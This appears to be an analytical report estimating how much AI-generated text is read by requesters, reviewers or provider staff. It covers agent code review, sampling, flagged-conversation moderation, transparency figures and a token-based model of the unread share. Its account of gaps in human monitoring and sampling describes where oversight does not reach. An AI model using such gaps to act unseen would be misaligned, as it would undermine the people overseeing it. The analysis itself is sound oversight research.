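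Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had longer queues and inspected each change less carefully. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved during those months, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the predicted low-effort comments. In contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a larger study of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

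Industry data has the same weakness. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites figures from the software analytics company Faros showing that the median review took more than five times as long as before and that the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. The review time can include hours when a pull request sat in a queue. The 31.3% increase is given without a starting level, so if it refers to the share of pull requests, it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 53%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market.

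### Why acceptance isn't reading

The acceptance rate of an AI coding tool can understate or overstate how much of its output programmers read. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and the acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. If a programmer is shown 100 suggestions, reads 80 and accepts 30, the acceptance rate is 30%, even though the programmer read 80% of the outputs. With an agent, the rate can overstate reading, because a programmer can accept a thousand lines with one click after reading only the summary.

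Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers accept 60% of AI-generated code into their projects. This figure covers AI-generated code in general, not autocomplete specifically, and doesn't show how much of the code anyone read. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, and just over half of the merged requests went in without further changes. By contrast, Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones. These merge rates don't show how much anyone read either, because projects may reject a change after careful reading or let it lapse because nobody opened it.

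### Can tests, summaries and sampling replace reading?

Companies that produce a great deal of AI-written code increasingly argue that reading every line is the wrong goal. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji. If a person spent ten minutes on each, review alone would take

30,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 5,000 hours a day,

or the full working day of 625 people. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* proposes that AI systems should do the detailed checking while engineers judge whether a change does what they intended and whether its risks are acceptable.

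At Anthropic, several AI reviewers examine every pull request, while people review regulated or critical code and a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier ones (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*). Cat Wu described a similar division in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A named owner manually reviews all changes to the core of the product, but AI review can be the only review for its outer layers. O'Reilly reports that Wu described a stricter rule, under which engineers must understand every line an agent creates, at least "for now", so the company's practice may have loosened over time.

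The evidence that automated code review works is mixed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that its AI reviewer finds problems in 84% of large pull requests and that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That error rate is hard to interpret, because an engineer has to read a finding before marking it incorrect. In Clinton's test, which is more useful, Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Whatever review Anthropic used at the time had missed all of these bugs.

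Outside Anthropic, Clinton cites the customer-service company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. At the software company Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most new code. Incidents rose roughly in proportion, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, so each change was about as risky as before. But Faros found that incidents per pull request had more than tripled. These companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of reading less.

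Data from public projects don't clearly show how much of an agent's work people see, either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Human reviewers might improve the code, but people may also choose to review changes that already look promising. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers later reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for those written by people. Codex may make fewer mistakes, but developers can only reverse the ones they notice.

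Tests can fail to catch problems that a person would find. One of Manji's engineers reran a test that had passed in the automated system, and it failed three times out of five. In another case at the startup, a script wrongly recorded four merges as having passed their checks. Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values, and least useful when they only read the diff. This supports the argument against line-by-line reading, but it doesn't justify leaving people out of review.

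The value of sampling depends on how often a fault recurs. If reviewers read a random 5% of changes and the same fault occurs in *k* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

A random 5% sample of changes has a 5% chance of including a fault that occurs once, a 40% chance if it occurs ten times, and a 92% chance if it occurs fifty times. Reviewers can improve these chances by sampling riskier changes more often, as Anthropic does, but nobody reviews the other 95% of changes unless the developer who started the agent looks at them.

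## How many outputs do the providers' own staff read?

Employees and contractors of AI companies sometimes read users' conversations, usually because software has flagged them or because the company wants to grade its model's answers. The companies don't publish how often this happens. OpenAI has released the most detail, and it suggests that staff read far less than 1% of ChatGPT's replies.

### When staff may open a conversation

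OpenAI's help pages have long given four reasons for authorised employees and contractors to look at a user's conversations: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request, to handle a legal matter, and to improve the company's models. Users can opt out of the last. A user who asks for support probably expects someone to look at the chat, but people whose chats go to quality raters seldom know it. A rater might see a user's question about a tax form with two possible answers and mark the better one, and both answers then count as read.

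In 2025, Google told Gemini users that human reviewers, including contractors, read some of their chats, and advised them not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. By default, Anthropic's staff could open a Claude conversation only if the user had sent it as feedback or the company needed it to enforce its usage policy. Meta's terms for its assistant allowed both automated and manual review.

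The rating process mostly excludes business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train their models on business or API traffic by default, so raters have little reason to see it, though safety staff may still read flagged traffic. Google has treated paying API customers similarly, but lets reviewers read traffic from its free tier. Companies run many of their agents through the API, so the agents' outputs, which users are least likely to read, are also among the least likely to reach a rater.

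Some business customers expect the provider to keep no copy of their traffic, so its staff could not read it later. Anthropic now requires 30 days of storage for its strongest models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic wants to detect attacks spread over many requests. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and neither would look alarming alone. OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, searches for such patterns on the customer's systems or in storage that only the customer's keys can unlock, and software does the routine checking under both arrangements.

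### From an automated flag to a human reader

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation reaches the company's safety staff. OpenAI scans what users write and upload, using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful files. When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators for deeper review. Investigators then rate the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

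Taken literally, that means a person assesses every flag. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which the company updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The weaker statement is probably closer to the truth. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described a system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings automatically. Software could also remove customised versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's store without waiting for human review. People typically reviewed violations that could lead to an account being closed, and they handled appeals. A ban is therefore fairly good evidence that someone read part of a conversation, but a warning is not.

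Reviewers may also concentrate on the user's messages, since they want to know what the user intends. They probably see some of ChatGPT's replies when they examine a conversation in context, but if a flagged conversation has 40 replies, they may not read them all.

The best-documented case concerns an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Canadian police blame an 18-year-old, who allegedly shot eight people dead, wounded about 25 others and then killed herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT.

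In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that OpenAI had sent it to human review (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because staff saw no credible and imminent planning. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Some of them may have relied on a colleague's summary, so it is unclear how many read the messages themselves.

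The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary does not say whether any employee had read conversations from that account before then.

More reading would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025, since staff had already seen and discussed the first account. The threshold for a referral mattered more, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its revised rules. The second account involved a different kind of failure, because staff can't connect two sets of conversations unless the software flags both.

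The case has since brought these conversations many more potential readers. In March, the minister asked OpenAI to reconsider, for every message it had flagged in the past year, whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 5 December, CP24 reported that a California judge had ordered the publication of the shooter's conversations (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

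### How much a small team can read

OpenAI has described the reviewers who handle possible threats to other people as "a small team", in a blog post quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). It doesn't give a headcount. Suppose that there are 100 reviewers, who each work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on a case:

100 × 480 ÷ 5 = 9,600 cases a day.

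If a reviewer sees ten replies per case, the team reads 96,000 outputs a day, about 0.002% of the roughly 4.4 billion replies that ChatGPT may send. A team ten times as large would still read only 0.02%. These figures leave out the fraud investigators, child-protection moderators and quality raters who also read conversations at OpenAI, but the same limit on how much a person can read in a day applies to them.

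Some staff read a few users' conversations closely. In February 2026 OpenAI published a report on malicious uses of its models. One person described in it, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement, had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister and to edit status reports on covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Someone at OpenAI almost certainly read the conversations to write such an account, but investigations this detailed can cover only a tiny fraction of users.

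### Child-protection reports and legal demands

The largest count in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 is 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes them to law enforcement. That is about 700 a day, or one for every 6.3 million ChatGPT messages at the estimated rate for late 2026.

A person probably looked at most of the material behind these reports. In 2024, OpenAI's software temporarily removed images and videos that its classifiers had flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and a human moderator decided whether to report them. However, those classifiers scan files that users upload, so the moderator is checking an input and may never read ChatGPT's reply.

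The number of reports also differs from the number of items moderators examined. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and it counts supplementary reports. Moderators also look at flagged files that turn out to be legal, and the total excludes these. The number of reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later, according to TechStory, and by another 69% in the year after that. More users, more uploads and better detection could all have contributed, so the increase doesn't show how much more the staff are reading.

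Legal demands reach far fewer people. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other details such as names and payment records. It also received 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* adds what happened to the requests in the previous six months. Of 75 requests for content, 62 led to disclosure, covering 84 accounts. If each account had a year of history at ChatGPT's average rate of 25.7 messages a week,

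84 × 25.7 × 52 ≈ 112,000

replies would have gone to the authorities. That is a generous estimate, since a warrant may cover only a few days. The readers would be police officers and prosecutors. An OpenAI employee can export the files without reading them, although someone may check that they match the warrant.

| Event | OpenAI's count, January–June 2026 | Must an employee or contractor have read an output? |
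|---|---|---|
| Report to NCMEC | 126,597 | No, though a moderator has probably seen the uploaded file |
| Government request for content | 146 | No, staff can export the conversation unread |
| Government request for account details | 620 | No |
| Emergency request | 28 | No, though staff may read messages to judge the danger |
| Automatic warning | none on its transparency page | No |
| Closure of an account | none on its transparency page | Typically, at least part of the conversation |
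| Appeal by a user | none on its transparency page | Probably, to judge whether the decision was right |
| Referral to the police | none on its transparency page | Almost certainly |

That page gives no worldwide total for the events in the table that most clearly require a human reader. In the letter, O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about police referrals. A worldwide count of referrals would help, but it would still omit conversations that staff read and decided not to refer.

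### What the EU reports add

OpenAI publishes more detailed moderation data for the EU, but its categories make it hard to tell how many outputs people read. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that warnings appear under "suspension". Software can issue those warnings, so a high number of suspensions could involve very few human decisions. One piece of content can also appear several times if OpenAI took more than one action against it. For example, removing a shared conversation and closing the user's account count as two actions, even if one moderator decided on both after reading the text once.

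According to the same document, OpenAI received no orders in 2025 from EU member states to act against illegal content or provide information. Users and outside organisations can also send notices about content. OpenAI reviews the notices and closes those in which it finds no violation.

A small test shows how little a user can learn from that process. In September 2025, researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to submit 20 reports about harmful replies. Within two weeks they received one answer, which didn't specify the report it concerned, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test doesn't show how many of the reports staff read, because a reviewer could have read the other 19 and closed them without writing back, and software could have sent the one reply.

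More EU data should follow. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which puts it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Services in that tier must publish moderation reports every six months instead of once a year. The new reports will show more about human reading if OpenAI separates staff decisions from software decisions.

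### The voice-assistant precedent

No figure is available for the share of chatbot outputs that staff read, but Google once disclosed a similar figure for its voice assistant. In July 2019, after a contractor leaked recordings to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the company said its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of the audio snippets recorded by Google Assistant. They transcribed the speech to improve the software's speech recognition. Apple and Amazon also had people listening to recordings from their assistants.

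Many users had not realised this, and the companies changed their practices within months. Google and Apple paused the work and later limited it to users who had opted in. Amazon gave users a way to opt out.

It is tempting to apply the 0.2% to chatbots, but the numbers become implausible. For ChatGPT, it would mean

4.4 billion × 0.2% = 8.8 million replies a day.

At one minute each, reading them would occupy about 18,000 people full time. OpenAI also has less need for such a workforce, because language models can now do much of the grading and classification. The 2019 figure comes from one company's effort to improve speech recognition, before language models could do this work.

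### Usage research without human readers

OpenAI designed its research on what people do with ChatGPT so that the researchers would not read the chats. The study by Chatterji and colleagues covered 1.5 million chats, according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For*. Software removed personal details, automated classifiers labelled the messages, and the researchers worked only with the labels.

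The classifiers follow written prompts. For one prompt, the model must answer with a 1 or a 0 to show whether the last message in a conversation seems likely to be related to work. The prompt includes "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. Other prompts are used to identify the topic, or whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or just expressing something.

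A message such as "make it shorter" is hard to label without the text before it. A whole conversation can be just as hard, because some people use a single chat for everything from recipes to job applications. The researchers therefore had the model label one message at a time, with the previous ten as context, according to Forklightning, a newsletter by one of the study's authors.

To check whether the labels were right, people had to read messages and compare the labels with their own judgement. The team used public conversations from WildChat so that nobody had to read a private one. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist objects that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another.

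The objection is stronger for rare categories than for common ones. If a classifier agreed with people on 80% of 149 items, the margin of error would be about six percentage points each way, which is tolerable for a broad split between work and everything else. But a topic that makes up 2% of messages would appear only about three times in the sample. A larger sample would help less with the disagreement among annotators, because a question about Python from someone who hopes to change careers may not have one correct label. WildChat's users also differ from ordinary ChatGPT users, so a classifier could do well on one group and worse on the other.

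OpenAI has continued this work in Signals, its public data series on ChatGPT use. OpenAI says it samples 100,000 messages a month and has software classify them "without any human reading them". At 4.4 billion messages a day, that is about one message in 1.3 million. Even if researchers read the entire sample, the share of outputs that people read would hardly change. The sample leaves out Codex and business accounts, as well as users who have declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training (OpenAI, 2026).

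OpenAI adds random noise to the results before it publishes them, a technique known as differential privacy. The noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any single message. Each message can appear in up to 21 of the tables that OpenAI calculates, with a weight of at most 1.5, so the most it can change them, measured as a distance across all the tables, is

√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.9.

Noise on that scale makes little difference to a worldwide share based on 100,000 messages, but it matters more for narrower groups, such as one topic in one US state. The noise protects users from outsiders who might try to work backwards from the tables, and the automated classification protects them from the researchers.

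Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which has a model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions of groups above a minimum size. OpenAI's classifiers sort messages into categories that researchers chose in advance, whereas Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. However, the analysts depend on the model to include whatever was unusual about a conversation in its summary. OpenRouter's study worked almost entirely from metadata rather than the text of conversations.

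### Conversations that outsiders can read

Researchers outside the companies can read several large collections of conversations in full. The best known, WildChat, offered free access to chatbots to people who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. Its latest version contains 4.8 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Anyone can read the public version, which leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

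The people who study WildChat read very little of it. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) analysed its 37,845 conversations from Australia. They reviewed 100 by hand to develop categories, such as housing and immigration, and then had a model apply them. They also compared the model's labels with human ones for 100 randomly chosen conversations. Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.715, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even if the two sets of 100 don't overlap, they make up only 0.5% of the Australian conversations.

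*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu 2026) covers 4.30 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat. LMSYS-Chat comes from a demonstration chatbot and a site where people compare models, and ShareChat consists of chats that users made public through share links. After a first screen removed user messages unlikely to be political, two models labelled the rest, and people checked a sample of the labels. Zu wanted to know what people ask for, so the models did not label the chatbots' replies, and the study provides almost no information about them.

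Other researchers ask users for their chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export all their ChatGPT conversations, 202,590 in total. A script on the participants' own computers removed names and contact details before the upload. To limit costs, the researchers gave the model that assigned topics only the first five exchanges of each conversation. They checked their classifiers against human labels and read some of the conversations in which users expressed feelings or opinions.

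These donors are also unusual. They do small paid tasks online, two thirds are men, and they were willing to sell their chat history. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about an affair or a criminal charge might well have declined. But a donated history includes everything a person used ChatGPT for, whereas a share link usually leads to a conversation someone thought worth showing to others.

The largest collection to reach outsiders may be the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that The New York Times and other publishers sought in their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to look for copies of their articles, and the users had never agreed to share these conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over de-identified versions, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that nearly all of the conversations were unrelated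 to the case.

| Collection | Conversations | How outsiders get access |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times lawsuit | 20 million | Court order, for the parties' lawyers and experts |
| WildChat | 4.8 million | Users agreed to publication in return for free access |
| LMSYS-Chat | 991,075 after cleaning | Users accepted the terms of a public test site |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 | Paid donations from 1,252 users |
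| ShareChat | 129,337 after cleaning | Users created public links |

Lawyers can't read 20 million conversations either. At one minute each, it would take a single person working 2,000 hours a year

20,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 167 years.

They will presumably search for passages that match newspaper articles and read only the matches, so they won't read most of the conversations made available to them.

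### Privacy and missed problems

Providers have good reasons to keep human readers away from most conversations. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of conversations in which users express themselves rose over three years from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. People may stop confiding in a chatbot about an illness or a marriage if they think a contractor could be reading. In its own work, OpenAI uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal details and is designed to take context into account. But a story about the only dentist in a small town can identify someone even after the software has removed every name.

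The cost is that staff who read only flagged conversations don't see what the software misses. A provider can partly fix this by having people read a random sample of conversations that its software did not flag. If they read *n* and find no problems, the true rate is probably below

3 ÷ *n*,

with about 95% confidence. Reading 3,000 replies without finding a problem would put the rate below one in 1,000. At ChatGPT's scale, that could still mean up to 4.4 million bad replies a day. Users who volunteered could supply the sample. As with code review, sampling can reveal common failures, such as a recurring mistake in medical advice, but it is nearly useless for finding one person who is planning an attack.

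Rare threats need automated detection, but someone must then read what it flags. Suppose 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in 10 million, are planning violence. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would also flag about 120,000 people who pose no threat. Reviewers would have to open the conversations of roughly 1,000 innocent users for each dangerous one. Lowering the threshold to catch the last 1% would expose more private conversations to staff, and a provider that skipped human review would send police to the homes of innocent users, such as people writing crime novels.

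## What fraction is read by the requester, by a reviewer, or by nobody?

Under middle assumptions, about 65% of AI outputs go unread. Requesters read about 28%, and customers, colleagues and other recipients read about 7%. Reviewers add well under 1%, since providers' staff can open only a tiny share of conversations and colleagues see only some of the code. If all the assumptions lean in the same direction, the unread share could be as low as 31% or as high as 84%.

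### The formula and its inputs

The share of outputs that people read is a sum over kinds of traffic:

share read = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Here *s* is the share of all outputs that are of one kind, and *r* is the chance that somebody reads an output of that kind. If half of all outputs were chat replies with a 90% chance of being read, and the other half were spam checks with a 1% chance, people would read 45.5% of the total.

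The table divides the world's traffic into five kinds. The low column combines the values that give the smallest share of outputs read, so it has fewer chat replies but more agent outputs than the high column.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies a day | 6 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | Inferred from ChatGPT's messages |
| Chance that someone reads one | 80% | 90% | 98% | Assumed |
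| Chatbots' intermediate outputs a day | 9 billion | 9 billion | 3 billion | Measured in one workplace product, assumed elsewhere |
| Chance that someone reads one | 0% | 0% | 0% | Assumed |
| Search summaries a day | 2 billion | 3 billion | 4 billion | Assumed |
| Chance that someone reads one | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Agents' outputs a day | 6 billion | 3 billion | 2 billion | Inferred from token counts |
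| Chance that someone reads one | 5% | 15% | 40% | Assumed |
| Other software's outputs a day | 20 billion | 12 billion | 6 billion | Assumed |
| Chance that someone reads one | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumed |

The 9 billion chat replies come from doubling ChatGPT's estimated 4.4 billion messages a day. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat made about 2.5 model calls per message, or 1.5 intermediate outputs per reply. The middle column uses one intermediate output per reply because consumers probably trigger fewer searches than office workers.

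Thompson (2026), who tracks how much text AI models produce, quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that over 2 billion people used AI Overviews, the summaries in Google search. If each person got one or two summaries a day, the total would be 2 to 4 billion a day. Google may show one stored summary to many people who type the same query, which would mean fewer outputs with more readers each.

The number of agent outputs follows from their length. OpenRouter found that an average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens in October 2026. If agents use 65% of a world total of 400 trillion tokens a day, they make

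400 trillion × 65% ÷ 86,200 ≈ 3 billion requests a day.

The low column uses 20 quadrillion tokens a month and OpenRouter's figure of 79% for the agents' share. The high column uses 8 quadrillion tokens and a 65% share. The 65% is lower because OpenRouter's data leave out the ChatGPT app and Google's search pages, where people make most of the requests.

A coding job averages about nine outputs. If each has a 15% chance of being read, people read about 1.35 outputs per job, for example the closing summary in three jobs out of four and an average of 0.6 other outputs per job. At 5%, they would read only the summary, and in fewer than half of all jobs. At 40%, they would read the summary and follow a good part of the work.

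The estimate for other software is the weakest in the table. The category includes help-desk replies that customers read closely, translations that someone may read later, and spam checks that nobody sees. Its figure of 12 billion is roughly what remains after allowing for the other kinds. Chatbots' 18 billion outputs would use about 63 trillion tokens if they were as long as OpenRouter's average human request, and agents would use 260 trillion. That leaves 77 trillion tokens for the 15 billion search summaries and other outputs, or about 5,000 each, which is plausible for requests that include a document or a few web pages.

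### The share by outputs

The middle column adds up to 36 billion outputs a day. Chat replies and chatbots' intermediate outputs each make up 25% of them, search summaries and agents 8.3% each, and other software 33.3%:

(25% × 90%) + (25% × 0%) + (8.3% × 50%) + (8.3% × 15%) + (33.3% × 20%) ≈ 35%.

The low column gives 16% and the high column 69%. Both are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction, though an individual input could fall outside its range.

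Most unread outputs were never meant for a person to read. In the middle case, people read 80% of chat replies and search summaries. Agents contribute little to the unread total because they produce only about one output in twelve, well below their 21% share on OpenRouter.

### The share by output tokens

The fraction read is lower when measured in tokens instead of outputs, because people can open a reply without seeing all the text the model generated for it. Some of that text is hidden reasoning. Half of the output tokens OpenRouter handles are reasoning, according to TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, which summarises a talk by OpenRouter's chief operating officer. Readers also skip some of the text they can see. Participants in the laboratory study of AI Overviews spent about two thirds of the time a full reading would take.

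For chat, the share of output tokens that people read is then

50% visible × 90% opened × ⅔ looked at = 30%.

The same steps give 17% for search summaries and 7% for other software. For agents, suppose that a nine-output job has a 500-token summary, eight commands or edits of 200 tokens each, and as much reasoning as all nine outputs combined. If people read the outputs described above but skip a third of the text, they see about 8% of the tokens.

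| Kind of traffic, middle case | Average output | Output tokens a day | Share that people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, including intermediate outputs | 420 tokens, measured on OpenRouter | 7.6 trillion | 30% |
| Search summaries | 200 tokens, assumed | 0.6 trillion | 17% |
| Agents | 860 tokens, inferred from OpenRouter's data | 2.6 trillion | 8% |
| Other software | 200 tokens, assumed | 2.4 trillion | 7% |
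| All | 365 tokens | 13.1 trillion | 21% |

The total is 3.3% of the world's 400 trillion tokens a day, at the top of the range that OpenRouter's data suggested for late 2026. The low case assumes that the visible share is 40% and that people look at half of the text they open. The high case assumes 60% and nine tenths.

| What we count | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that someone reads | 16% | 35% | 69% |
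| Output tokens that someone reads | 7% | 21% | 43% |

Counting tokens instead of outputs also changes each kind of traffic's share of the total. A one-word spam verdict and a long answer about pension rules each count as one output, but the answer may contain several hundred times as many tokens. In the middle case, agents account for 8% of outputs and 20% of output tokens.

### Requesters, recipients and reviewers

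In the middle case, people read about 10 billion chat replies, search summaries and agent outputs a day, or 28% of all outputs, and the reader is usually the requester. People read another 2.4 billion outputs, or 7%, from other software, where the reader is often a customer or a colleague rather than the person who set the software up.

Colleagues who review code add little to the share of outputs that anyone reads. If half of the 3 billion agent outputs are for coding, a fifth of those are edits that end up in a pull request, and a colleague reads half of those edits, reviewers read 150 million outputs a day, or 0.4% of the world total. The developer who started the agent has probably read some of the same edits.

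Provider staff could not make up the difference. Suppose that 1,000 reviewers each read 1,000 messages a day:

1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2.5 billion = 0.04% of ChatGPT's daily messages in mid-2025.

If one person could read 1,000 messages in an eight-hour day, reading all 2.5 billion daily messages would take 2.5 million people, and reading a 1% sample would take 25,000. At 4.4 billion messages a day, reading them all would take 4.4 million people. These figures are illustrative, and the assumed pace is optimistic because it leaves 29 seconds per message, enough to read about 150 tokens.

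### Could people read it all?

If AI models wrote more than people had time to read, some of the text would have to go unread whatever anyone's habits were. One billion people who each read AI text for ten minutes a day could read

1 billion × 10 × 317 ≈ 3.2 trillion tokens.

That reading speed may be slightly too fast for AI text. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human-written articles with AI rewrites, using a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict reading times rather than timing people as they read the articles. The rewrites had higher predicted times per word, but slightly lower total times because they were shorter.

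A world total of 5 to 12 quadrillion tokens a month is about 170 to 400 trillion a day. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites the research group Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month, which is slightly above that range.

How many of these tokens people could read depends heavily on what share are output. When a company reports only a total, Thompson assumes that 25% of its tokens are output. Epoch AI models three kinds of request, each with 1,000 output tokens. The one for general use has 8,000 input tokens, and the two for agents' work have 25,000 and 128,000.

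| Output share | Basis | Most that people could read at 5 quadrillion tokens a month | At 12 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Thompson's assumption | 8% | 3% |
| 11% | Epoch AI, general use | 17% | 7% |
| 6% | Aubakirova and colleagues' averages for late 2025 | 32% | 13% |
| 4% | Epoch AI, shorter agent requests | 49% | 21% |
| 0.8% | Epoch AI, longer agent requests | all of it | all of it, barely |
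| 0.4% | Willison's coding session | all of it | all of it |

If 6% of tokens are output, those billion readers could read at most about an eighth to a third of the text. If 0.4% are output, they could read all of it and have time left over. So we can't conclude from reading capacity alone that most AI text goes unread.

The middle case also passes this test. In it, people read 2.7 trillion tokens a day, which would take 1.2 billion people about seven minutes each. The total covers other chatbots, search summaries and text that companies produce for their customers as well as ChatGPT, so it is plausible even though seven minutes seems like a lot for someone who sends ChatGPT four messages a day.

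Capacity is more of a constraint in companies that use AI heavily. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month and estimates that this meant about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Reading that much would take

1,000,000 ÷ 317 ÷ 60 ≈ 53 hours.

An employee who did nothing but read for eight hours would get through only 15% of this text. That figure uses Epoch AI's assumed output share of about 4%. At the 1% that OpenRouter reports for agents, reading all of it would take about 12 hours, and at the 0.4% of Willison's session it would take five. Meta's employees almost certainly leave much of it unread because they have other work to do, but at the lowest output share they could read it all within an eight-hour day.

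The share of output that people have time to read could become much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in use at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with a large open model. That is 43 trillion to 1,700 trillion tokens a day, or 14 to 540 times what a billion people could read in ten minutes each. Actual output is probably far lower, but Epoch AI expects the chips' capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, much faster than the time people have for reading will grow.

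### Which inputs matter most?

The table shows which measurements would improve the estimate. Each row changes one input from the middle case, in which people read 35% of outputs and 21% of output tokens.

| Input | Range tried | Outputs that someone reads | Output tokens that someone reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading other software's outputs | 5% to 50% | 30% to 45% | 20% to 23% |
| Model calls per chat message | 2.5 to 1.25 | 31% to 43% | 18% to 27% |
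| Chance of reading a chat reply | 80% to 98% | 32% to 37% | 19% to 22% |
| Calls per agent task | 30 to 3 | 34% to 37% | 20% to 23% |
| Output share of all tokens | 6% to 2% | 35% | 11% to 34% |
| Portion of an opened text that people look at | one half to nine tenths | 35% | 16% to 28% |

If we count outputs, the most important unknown in the table is how often somebody reads the outputs that ordinary software requests. Chat habits matter much less, because people probably read at least 80% of chat replies in the low case. Knowing exactly how many they read would narrow the range by about five percentage points.

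The number of calls per agent task also has a small effect, even though it varies enormously. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes research in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as code chat, and token use varied by up to 30 times when the same agent repeated the same task. The agents also could not predict their own token use. But the world's token total limits the total number of agent calls, so more calls per task means fewer tasks. The row above holds the total at 3 billion calls and changes only the number per task.

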